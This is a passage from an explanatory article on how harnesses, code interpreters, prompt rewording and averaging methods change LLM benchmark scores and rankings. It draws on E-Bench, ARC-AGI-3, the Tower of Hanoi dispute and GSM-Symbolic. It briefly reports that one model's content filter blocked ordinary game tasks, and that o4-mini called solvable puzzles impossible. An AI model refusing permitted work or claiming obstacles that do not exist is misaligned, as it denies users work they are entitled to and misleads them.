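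A third ranking uses each model's best result and puts GPT-3.5 first at 92%, followed by GPT-4o at 88% and GPT-4o-mini at 83%. The gap between the top two is small enough to be due to chance. This ranking better reflects what the models can do, but it depends on how many prompts the testers tried. Across all ten conditions, GPT-4o came first in six, GPT-3.5 in three and GPT-4o-mini in one, sometimes by only one or two percentage points.

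The Game of 24 is an extreme case. Averaged over all 14 tasks, the success rates with the interpreter were 69% for GPT-4o, 64% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5. With the added sentence they were 72%, 65% and 42%, so the ranking stayed the same. The leader changed on only one other task, BoxLift.

### Eleven models with and without a code tool

Rankings of much newer models also change when their tools change. In *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of three products from the Chinese company Tencent: a video game, a music service and a meeting planner. In one task, the model has to find the earliest hour when four employees are all free, book the smallest room that fits them, and add the meeting to everyone's calendar.

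The model does this with 25 to 33 ready-made tools, such as one that searches for employees and one that books a room. A program then compares the resulting database with the correct one, and a single wrong or extra change fails the whole task. In the version with code, the model gets one more tool, which runs Python programs that can call the other tools. A short loop can then replace dozens of separate calls. Everything else stays the same. Each model attempted every task three times with the code tool and three times without it. These are the average success rates:

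| Model | Without code | With code | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 77.6% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 77.2% | 5.2 |
| Opus-4.8 | 68.8% | 81.1% | 12.3 |
| Grok-4.5 | 66.1% | 69.2% | 3.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3% | 61.0% | 8.7 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50.9% | 61.9% | 11.0 |
| Hy3 | 50.2% | 64.4% | 14.2 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 47.9% | 53.0% | 5.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 42.6% | 62.5% | 19.9 |
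| MiniMax-M3 | 41.1% | 46.9% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 47.7% | 13.2 |

Code helped every model, but some gained more than others, which changed the ranking. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 ranked first without code, 5.0 points ahead of Anthropic's Opus-4.8. With code, Opus-4.8 gained 8.5 points more than Kimi-K3 and ranked first, 3.5 points ahead of it. Nine of the 55 pairs of models changed order.

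Some of these changes may be noise. With 323 tasks, chance could move each score by about four points in either direction, so Kimi-K3's 1.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. A twelfth model, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.1, could not complete some tasks because its content filter blocked them, including one about deleting friends in the game. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared all 12 models on the 265 tasks it did complete. Removing the other 58 tasks was enough to drop Qwen-3.7-Max from sixth to eighth among the original 11 models in the setting without code, so the middle of the ranking is fragile too. Kimi-K3 still led without code, and Opus-4.8 still led with it.

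Gemini-3.5-Flash's rank with code is uncertain for another reason. It scores 62.5% in the main results, which puts it sixth, but 59.1% in the paper's cost comparison, which would put it eighth. It also scores 59.1% on the smaller set of 265 tasks, so somebody probably copied that figure into the wrong table.

Rankings also depend on how successes are counted. Without code, Opus-4.8 ranks second if at least one of three runs must succeed, third by average success rate, and fourth if all three runs must succeed. The corresponding figures with code are hard to compare with these because they apparently leave out some tasks. For nine of the 11 models, they match whole numbers of tasks out of 284 but not out of 323.

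Zheng and colleagues write that the models that rose in the ranking tend to use the code tool effectively, and that Gemini-3.5-Flash and Opus-4.8 did more than 90% of their work through it. But frequent use can't be the whole explanation, because the two models that gained the least also used code often. Grok-4.5 used it in all three runs on 95% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 on 94%. In the equation from the section on accuracy, the code rate was close to 1 for all four models, but they differed in how much the code helped.

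The paper doesn't establish why it helped Opus-4.8 so much more than Kimi-K3. Opus may write better programs, but the way the benchmark was built could also favour it. An earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the tasks with the help of code and was one of three models that checked the solutions. GPT-5.5 also checked them but gained only 5.2 points, which is some evidence against this second explanation. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right because Zheng and colleagues have not released the tasks.

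On some tasks, a model used code in only one or two of its three runs, although the request, tools and starting database were identical each time. Average success on these tasks was 52.5% without the code tool and 57.7% with it. An evaluation with one run per task would have labelled each of these tasks "code" or "no code", and a second run might have reversed the label. Gemini-3.5-Flash had no such tasks because it always used code, while Seed-2.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a sizeable number.

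*E-Bench* compares two tool settings and keeps the wording of each request the same in both, so it provides no evidence of how rewording the tasks would affect the ranking.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

Settings that have nothing to do with code can change a ranking just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

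ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, explained the two setups in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when the earlier GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap of 62.7% against 99.9%. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The difference ARC Prize describes is in how the software handles the model's memory, and its account of the setups doesn't mention running code.

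ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with code in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, where the model wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted patrol movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

The harness also changes how much other settings matter. In the standard harness, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, about twice its score at low effort. In the adapted harness it scored at least 96.7% at every level. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap is nearly as large when both harnesses use maximum effort, 62.7% against 98.6%.

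Faisal reports that under the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2 leads with 100%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 97.7% and Gemini 4 Argon with 97.5%. The page gives one score per model and doesn't label the harness. The scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini match their adapted scores, so Fable's probably comes from an adapted setup too.

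Without labels, the same list can overstate progress. It shows an apparent jump of 92 points, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The July score predates ARC Prize's decision to report both setups. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a smaller but still large gain of about 55 points.

There is disagreement about which setup is fairer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness held GPT-5.6 Sol back. In one game, the model solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its conversation, whereas no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings any customer can switch on are acceptable,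 but a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format is not.

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize now treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and reports their results separately. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes the comparison consistent but puts a model at a disadvantage if its maker built it to rely on retained reasoning. The adapted harness removes this disadvantage, but its rankings reflect both the model and its maker's software.

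The harness alone doesn't produce a near-perfect result like GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, since much the same settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published when Astra came out, understates the model's contribution by attributing the score to the software.

### Rewording the questions

Unlike the settings discussed so far, a paraphrase should not change what a model can use or what it is told to do. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) measured how paraphrasing alone affects scores and rankings. They tested 23 models on three benchmarks that don't call for code: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; SQuAD, in which the model finds answers in a passage of text; and AMEGA, which asks open questions about medical cases.

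The researchers had a language model rewrite every item twice, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by keeping the words but changing the grammar, for example from active to passive. The models being tested then answered the original and both rewrites at temperature 0. To compare rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so it is 1 if the ranking doesn't change.

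| Benchmark | Average loss, synonyms | τ, synonyms | Average loss, grammar | τ, grammar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 0.98 | 1.64 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer, %) | 3.38 | 0.93 | 2.72 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

MMLU had the largest loss but the most stable ranking, because most models lost about the same amount. The 18 models that originally scored above 60% all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, while the original scores of all 23 models ranged from 13% to 86%.

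On the other two benchmarks the losses were smaller, but more models changed places. Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. Their example, GPT-4.1-Nano, fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD after the synonym changes, but the differences in score were small. The four models that overtook it were within half a point of it both before and after the changes, on the measure that fits these ranks, which scores how similar an answer is in meaning to the correct one. When models are this close, almost any change will reorder them. A τ of 0.87 among 23 models means that about 16 of 253 pairs swapped.

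In *E-Bench*, nine of 55 model pairs swapped order when the models got the code tool, which gives a τ of about 0.67. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and models, but it fits the score changes. The code tool raised scores by 3 to 20 points, depending on the model, while synonyms lowered most models' MMLU scores by nearly equal amounts.

Part of the loss on MMLU may also have occurred simply because some rewrites changed the question. One item asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a well-known theory. The rewrite changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the theories by name might well hesitate. The rewriting model made these changes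 even though the researchers had told it to keep technical terms.

Lost terminology might also help explain why, surprisingly, larger models' scores fell more on MMLU than smaller models' did. Removing the names of the theories does more harm to a model that can use them. A very weak model's score also has little room to fall, and the smallest model tested got only 13% right to begin with. On SQuAD and AMEGA, where lost terminology may be less of a problem, larger models' scores tended to fall less.

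This experiment reworded the questions, whereas most of the prompt changes discussed earlier affected the instructions around them. Kostić and colleagues cite 2024 work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which paraphrasing the instructions was enough to change how models ranked.

### A score that depends on the other methods

How a study averages its results can change a ranking even when the models' outputs stay the same. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues compare prompting methods by the normalised score described earlier, which measures each method's success rate on a task against the best rate any method reached on it. A task where the best method reaches 37% therefore counts as much as one where the best method reaches 100%.

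The drawback is that a method's normalised score depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In GPT-4o's Game of 24 results, forced text has the best success rate, 23%, if we exclude the three methods the researchers propose and the AutoGen instructions joined to the question. Its normalised score is then 23/23 = 1.00. Adding the joined AutoGen instructions, which reach 88%, cuts that score to 23/88 = 0.26, although GPT-4o's prose answers are unchanged.

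One task can shift the whole average. These are GPT-4o's normalised scores over all 14 tasks, calculated from the published success rates, before and after the joined AutoGen instructions enter the comparison:

| Method | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code interpreter | 88.4 | 84.0 |
| Forced text | 86.0 | 80.4 |
| Question alone | 85.3 | 81.0 |
| AutoGen instructions as system prompt | 84.3 | 79.8 |
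| Analysis first, then code | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| Forced code | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| AutoGen instructions joined to the question | – | 84.9 |

Every other method's score falls. None could have risen, because adding a method can never lower the best result on a task. Forced text loses 5.6 points and forced code only 1.6, so forced text goes from 3.6 points ahead to slightly behind. A reader would conclude from the "before" column that GPT-4o should answer in prose, but from the "after" column that the choice hardly matters. The plain averages, 65% for prose and 67% for code, do not change between the two comparisons.

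Normalised scores are no use for ranking models either, because each model's score is relative to its own best result. On BoxNet, GPT-3.5's best success rate was 12%, which normalises to 1.00. GPT-4o solved 33% of the same problems with the AutoGen system prompt, which normalises to only 0.89.

Averages over models are also hard to compare, because the researchers could not test every method on every model. The code interpreter's average of 76.3 covers only the three GPT models, on which forced code averages 75.3. Forced code has a higher overall average, 77.2, because that figure includes three other models, among them o1-preview, which scored 93.3.

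## What a score with or without code says about reasoning

A success rate is the share of answers a model gets right. Saying that the model can or can't reason requires an inference from those answers to the abilities behind them, and people who agree on the scores can still disagree about that inference.

### Four abilities in one score

To answer a question, a model has to understand the problem, choose a method, turn the method into a procedure, and carry it out. Earlier examples show a failure at each step. GPT-4o misunderstood a date question when it wrote a program that used the day the program ran as "today". In the Game of 24 it often chose a poor method, guessing instead of searching. A search program that ignores brackets is a faulty procedure for a sensible method. When GPT-4o got mid-sized multiplications wrong in prose, it most likely made a mistake carrying out the procedure.

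If a right answer requires all four, and lucky guesses are rare, the success rate is a product:

S = u × m × d × e.

Here u is the probability that the model understands the problem, m that it then chooses a workable method, d that it devises a correct procedure for that method, and e that it carries out the procedure without error. The score gives only the product of these four. A model that understands every puzzle but gets each of 1,023 steps right with 99.9% probability will finish without a mistake 36% of the time, which is the same score as a model that understands only 36% of the puzzles but makes no errors on those.

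Running code raises e to nearly 1, because Python almost always executes a program correctly. It can also change the other three terms, since a model may choose a different method when it writes code and has to spell out the procedure. The gap between a model's scores in prose and in code is therefore not a clean measure of how well it carries out steps.

### Three views of what code shows

Some researchers hold that when a model writes code, the computer running it does the reasoning, so prose is the proper test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles without tools. They compare the models to a student who has to integrate by hand in an exam, although software could give the answer at once, because the teacher wants to see whether the student understands. They also argue that a model that can't reliably follow a sequence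 of steps can hardly write complex code. But they accept that tools become informative when no program for the problem is known and the model has to work one out.

Others count devising a correct program as reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, says evaluations should "distinguish reasoning from typing". Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, similarly argue that a model without tools has to simulate thousands of steps itself, while a problem solver would pass that work to a suitable tool.

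A middle view is that the two conditions measure different abilities and need separate scores. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) comes close to it, though its tool checks moves on a puzzle board and doesn't run Python. Models either gave a whole solution at once or made moves, checked the board for broken rules and corrected themselves. Checking raised success rates by 4.8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model, and the paper describes reasoning depth and this kind of iteration as distinct axes of capability. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 only when it could check its moves, so one-shot scores alone would not have shown the improvement.

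Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "reasoning", which includes the term e for Shojaee and colleagues but not for Lawsen. The dispute that followed the Apple paper also raised questions of fact, some of which experiments could settle.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other N − 1 must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must move back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks need at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

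The same idea makes a very short program:

```python
def move(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

move(15, "A", "B", "C")
```

Changing the 15 to a 3 affects only the length of the output. The number of disks sets the difficulty when a model answers in prose but makes almost no difference when it writes code.

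Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles: swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. They mostly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without long reasoning, running each puzzle size 25 times with up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds solved none, starting at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the reasoning models approached that point, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

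Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers take this as further evidence of a limit on reasoning. But a model given the algorithm only has to carry it out, so the result mostly points to a failure of execution. For this puzzle, then, the prose score is weak evidence about the understanding that the exam comparison is supposed to test.

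### The replies and their errors

Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised two problems with the puzzles. In River Crossing, the Apple group added pairs but kept the boat at three places. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, yet the group gave models a zero for not solving it. In the Tower of Hanoi, each listed move takes about ten tokens, so a full list for more than 12 disks exceeds 64,000 tokens. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but gives no counts, and says the budget didn't allow enough trials for a proper sample.

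The criticism of River Crossing was right. The revised Apple paper drops the cases with six or more pairs, though it describes them as less suitable for testing planning because they need a larger boat. It also drops Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The argument about length doesn't explain why models failed at eight disks. Lawsen's first version assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, about where the models failed. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and the corrected estimate no longer matches the failures. Lawsen now suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model stopped to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made actual errors, with the first wrong move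 in an eight-disk puzzle typically coming around move 40 of 255.

Khan and colleagues made a similar mistake. They calculate that the models must run out of space at around 13 disks and say this matches the failures in the Apple paper, but those failures began with far fewer disks. They also argue that small errors add up, since a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete all 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time.

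A constant error rate is a fair baseline, but it doesn't fit the Apple results either. A model that typically fails around move 40 has an error rate of about one in 40 moves. At that rate, it would solve a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. So the moves must get harder to produce as the stack grows, perhaps because the model has more to keep track of.

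In a transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, lost track partway through a seven-disk puzzle. Its first 22 moves were correct. Every odd-numbered move in the shortest solution moves the smallest disk, but at move 23 the model moved disk 5, which broke the rules. It kept making invalid moves, and at move 63 it output a statement that it had finished. The shortest solution takes 127 moves for seven disks and 63 for six.

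### Follow-ups with shorter answers and with tools

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks. This is good evidence that output length was not the only cause of failure, although continuing from the middle may be harder in one way, since a model can't recite a familiar sequence from the start. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble from four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

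On River Crossing, the same study supports the critics. Given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles.

The clearest separation of devising from carrying out comes from Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*. They gave the Apple puzzles to two DeepSeek and two Qwen models under four conditions, with five runs each. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had these results in the Tower of Hanoi:

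| How the model answered | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listing the moves | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Listing the moves in stages, with notes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Writing code and working out its output itself | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Writing a program that Python ran | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The other three models also solved every size with Python, but without it they solved none above seven disks. Listing the moves for nine disks takes about 5,000 tokens, well within R1's limit of 64,000, so length doesn't explain that failure. The models could write a correct program but could not follow it for 511 moves, which agrees with Tong and colleagues' finding that models often misjudge the output of their own correct programs.

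Other results in this study are less reliable. Song and colleagues say they kept the Apple boat sizes, yet they report that R1's programs solved River Crossing with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs in four of five runs. Those puzzles have no solution with a three-person boat, so either the boat was larger or the grader accepted invalid answers. In the checkers puzzle, every model scored zero with three or more checkers a side, even with Python. Song and colleagues conclude that the task is still beyond the models, but a fault in the prompt or the grading is at least as likely, because three checkers a side allow only 140 arrangements and a simple search would find the 15-move solution at once.

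They also conclude that reasoning models consistently beat ordinary ones when both have tools. In the block puzzle this held when Python ran the programs, but when the models worked in stages with notes, the ordinary Qwen model beat its reasoning version at five and seven blocks. All four models got full marks on the Tower of Hanoi with Python and none on the checkers puzzle.

A model with a code interpreter still has to choose the method. Khan and colleagues gave two models a Python tool and a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o settled on a plausible but wrong rule, used Python to generate a full list of moves from it, and didn't detect that the list broke the constraints. OpenAI's o4-mini also started with a wrong plan, but it simulated the plan, found the failure and switched to a rule that worked. Both had the same kind of tool, so they differed in how they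 chose and checked a method. These are individual transcripts and don't show how often either model behaved this way.

Each side was partly right on the facts. The Apple group found that models do fail to carry out long sequences, and three other research groups saw the same failure at seven to nine disks. Its critics were right that some of the puzzles were impossible and that the same models could write a correct program. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that leading models lose accuracy when a task requires a chain of more than roughly 19 to 31 exact steps, and recommends handing such work to tools.

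The models in the dispute date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the number of disks at which they failed does not show what current models can do.

### New names and numbers in school problems

The GSM-Symbolic benchmark led to a similar argument over easier questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues, some of whom later worked on *The Illusion of Thinking*, took 100 problems from GSM8K and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants. The researchers took this as a sign of pattern matching instead of genuine reasoning.

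Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their statistical model gives each problem its own baseline difficulty, because fifty variants of one problem are not independent questions. Under the original prompt, only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy, compared with ten in an earlier analysis of theirs. The variants also contain larger numbers than the original problems, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

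Those eight models then received four other prompts, two in prose and two asking for a Python function. With the simpler code prompt, the effect remained significant in only one model, and barely (p = 0.0495). With the more structured code prompt, it disappeared in all eight. The prose prompts also removed it in most models, six with the simpler prompt and seven with the structured one, so the code results alone don't show an advantage for code.

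Microsoft's phi-2 gives the clearest evidence of a specific weakness. Its accuracy changed under both prose prompts but under neither code prompt, and with code the size of the numbers no longer affected it. This suggests that phi-2 could set up the problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic. For Google's gemma-2b, listing the given quantities in prose was enough to prevent the change, so it may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. The same drop in score can apparently come from different weaknesses.

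Długosz and colleagues ran the new prompts only on models that had already shown a significant effect. Some of those effects were probably due to chance and would have disappeared in a second test with any prompt. A result that isn't significant also doesn't mean there was no change. Their study weakens the claim that the models can't reason, but it doesn't show that they can.

A newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had little trouble with the variants. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested it on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems, comparing prose with a single program and with a program written in steps, where the output of each step was returned to the model.

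| Method | Original problems | Changed problems | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Program in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Kutakh had expected the single program to be the most robust method. It was the least robust, but the differences between the methods were not significant (p = 0.096). The result doesn't support the idea that code makes a model more robust, and it is too weak to show the opposite.

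Kutakh points out that the test also treats the three sets of answers as independent, although they come from the same problems. The 1,000 pairs come from 100 original problems, so one awkward problem can count many times. In one problem, Allan buys cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean the cannoli he buys or all those he now has. On the 11 changed versions of this problem, each code method failed nine times and prose failed twice. That difference of seven is about half the gap of 13 between prose and the single program in the fourth column of the table.

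Kutakh attributes another failure to the model's lack of basic understanding, but the answer key may be wrong. In the problem, Pat is filling a flower bed 111 feet long with flowers that grow 12 inches wide, leaving 1.5 feet between plants. Pat has 17 plants and buys the rest for $6 each. All three methods gave about $162 every time, while the key has $342. That figure comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the plants. Allowing 2.5 feet for each plant and its gap gives 44 plants, so Pat must buy 27, which cost $162.

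### Right answers with weaker reasoning

In the Apple dispute, models succeeded with code on problems they had failed in prose. *From Proof to Program* examines cases where a model gets the right answer both ways, and asks whether the solution with code is as well reasoned. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python should help but not be enough, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without a code interpreter. Claude Opus 4 used the interpreter on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. Reasoning models used it on about 50% more problems than the others.

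They judged reasoning in three ways, using only solutions with a correct final answer. GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions and picked the one with fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. A separate model trained to grade mathematical steps scored each solution. These are some of the results, in percent:

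| Model | Right answers without interpreter | Right answers with interpreter | Solution without interpreter preferred | Solution with interpreter preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Average of seven models | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 47.6 |

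On average, models gave more correct answers with the interpreter, but the judge slightly preferred the solutions written without it. With the interpreter, the share of missing steps rose from 46.2% to 48.8%, and the score for individual steps fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. Arithmetic errors became less common, while errors of logic and assumption became more common. The paper calls this tool-induced myopia, meaning that a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

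One problem is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the set from 6 to 11 by algebra. It then ran a script, which found two more sets, and wrote that the search strongly suggested there were no others. The answer is right, but the solution never rules out larger numbers. It needed to show that if the smallest number is above 6, any two of the products add up to more than the third. Checking the few remaining cases by computer would then have completed the proof, so the weakness is the missing step rather than the use of code.

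Two models are clear exceptions to the average. The judge preferred the solutions with code narrowly for o4-mini and by a wide margin for Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained the most right answers from the interpreter. Opus 4 also used the interpreter more than any other model, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that heavier use carries a greater risk. Yet the step grader gave Opus 4 a much lower score with the interpreter, 57.8% against 77.9% without it, so the measures conflict.

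Within most of the models, solutions with code compared worse as the number of interpreter calls rose. But harder problems probably lead to more calls, and solutions to them may have gaps with or without code. The missing-step measure can also penalise a valid approach that differs from the reference. In the paper's own reading of 70 solutions that all three measures had flagged, 54% had the problem, so it is real, but nearly half of even these most suspicious cases were acceptable.

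Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as helpful hints also made a difference. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to the model's ordinary ones with code 52.7% of the time, but the share of right answers fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The ordinary prompt is therefore better for getting a numerical answer, though the new one may be better for getting a proof.

### What a failure and a success can show

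A model can score low under one prompt even when it has the ability being tested. GPT-4o scored 5% in the Game of 24 under one prompt and 88% under another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), discussing whether models can work out what other people believe, lists three explanations for such failures: the model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when prompted, or it may represent the right information without acting on it. A single low score can't distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

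A model's own claim that a puzzle is impossible isn't reliable either. Without tools, o4-mini sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles logically impossible, including one with five pairs and a boat that holds three, which it solved when it could use Python.

The evidence that a model can't do a task is stronger when the model keeps failing under different prompts and with suitable tools, and when someone has checked that the task is solvable and the grading works. The Tower of Hanoi results come fairly close to meeting this standard for one narrow claim, that certain 2025 models could not list several hundred moves without a mistake. Shorter requests, notes and the algorithm itself did not help. The results don't support the wider claim that these models could not solve the puzzle.

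A success with code shows that the model can produce a working program for the task, provided the program computes the answer and doesn't just print a guess. It doesn't show that the model could carry out the same steps in prose, as R1's results with nine disks show. The model may not even have devised the program, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginners and a model can reproduce the solution from its training data. Success with 13 disks adds no evidence beyond success with three, because the same program solves both. Changing a rule so that the textbook program fails would better test whether the model can devise one itself.

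Someone who will use a model with an interpreter also can't rely on its prose score, even for a task that looks easy to program. GPT-4o did much better on the date questions in prose than in code, although the questions needed only short programs.

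## How to run and report an evaluation

GPT-4o did better on the date questions in prose and better on multiplication in code, so testing it in only one mode would have underrated it on one of the two tasks. A fuller evaluation tests the model on every question with text forced and with code forced, to compare the two modes, and with a free choice, to see which mode it picks.

The interpreter should stay connected in all three conditions. If the tester removed it for forced text, that condition would differ from free choice in both the instruction and the tools, and a tool description alone can change a model's behaviour. With the interpreter available, some answers will break the instruction. They should still count towards the condition's score, just as medical trials usually count patients who stop taking the drug. A model may break the instruction mostly on hard questions, so dropping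 those answers could inflate the score.

### Wordings that ask for the same thing

Each condition needs several prompts. A workable design uses five wordings, each placed once in the system prompt and once in the user message, for ten prompts per condition. The free-choice condition has no instruction about mode, so its wordings vary the general request.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) counts prompts as variants of the same prompt only if the task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring all stay the same. By this rule, forced text and forced code are separate conditions. A tester can average results over different wordings of the forced-code prompt, but averaging forced-code results with forced-text results would mix two different measurements.

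Testers often have a language model write the paraphrases, which may make the test too easy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied several types of change to the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and looked for the most harmful change of each type. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst paraphrase by GPT-4o lowered the score by an average of 0.4 points, while the worst change to individual words, such as typos or odd spacing, lowered it by 6.5. The paper suggests that a language model may tidy the text as it paraphrases. If users will write carelessly, some test prompts should be carelessly written too.

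The researchers accepted a prompt change if it didn't alter the correct answer or remove information needed to find it. A study of answer mode also needs a check that no wording hints at code or prose. For example, "compute the date" and "explain which date it is" have the same answer but may get different kinds of response.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

Repeating a prompt measures only the randomness between runs. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics about genes and asked for a ranked list of the top 20. Riasat ran each of two versions of the prompt ten times. Each model's lists were almost identical across runs of the same version, but sometimes differed between versions.

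Riasat measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. For two lists of 20 genes, that means 17, 3 and 20 shared genes. Ten matching lists from one prompt would have made Gemini's answer look reliable, even though the other prompt replaced 17 of the 20 genes.

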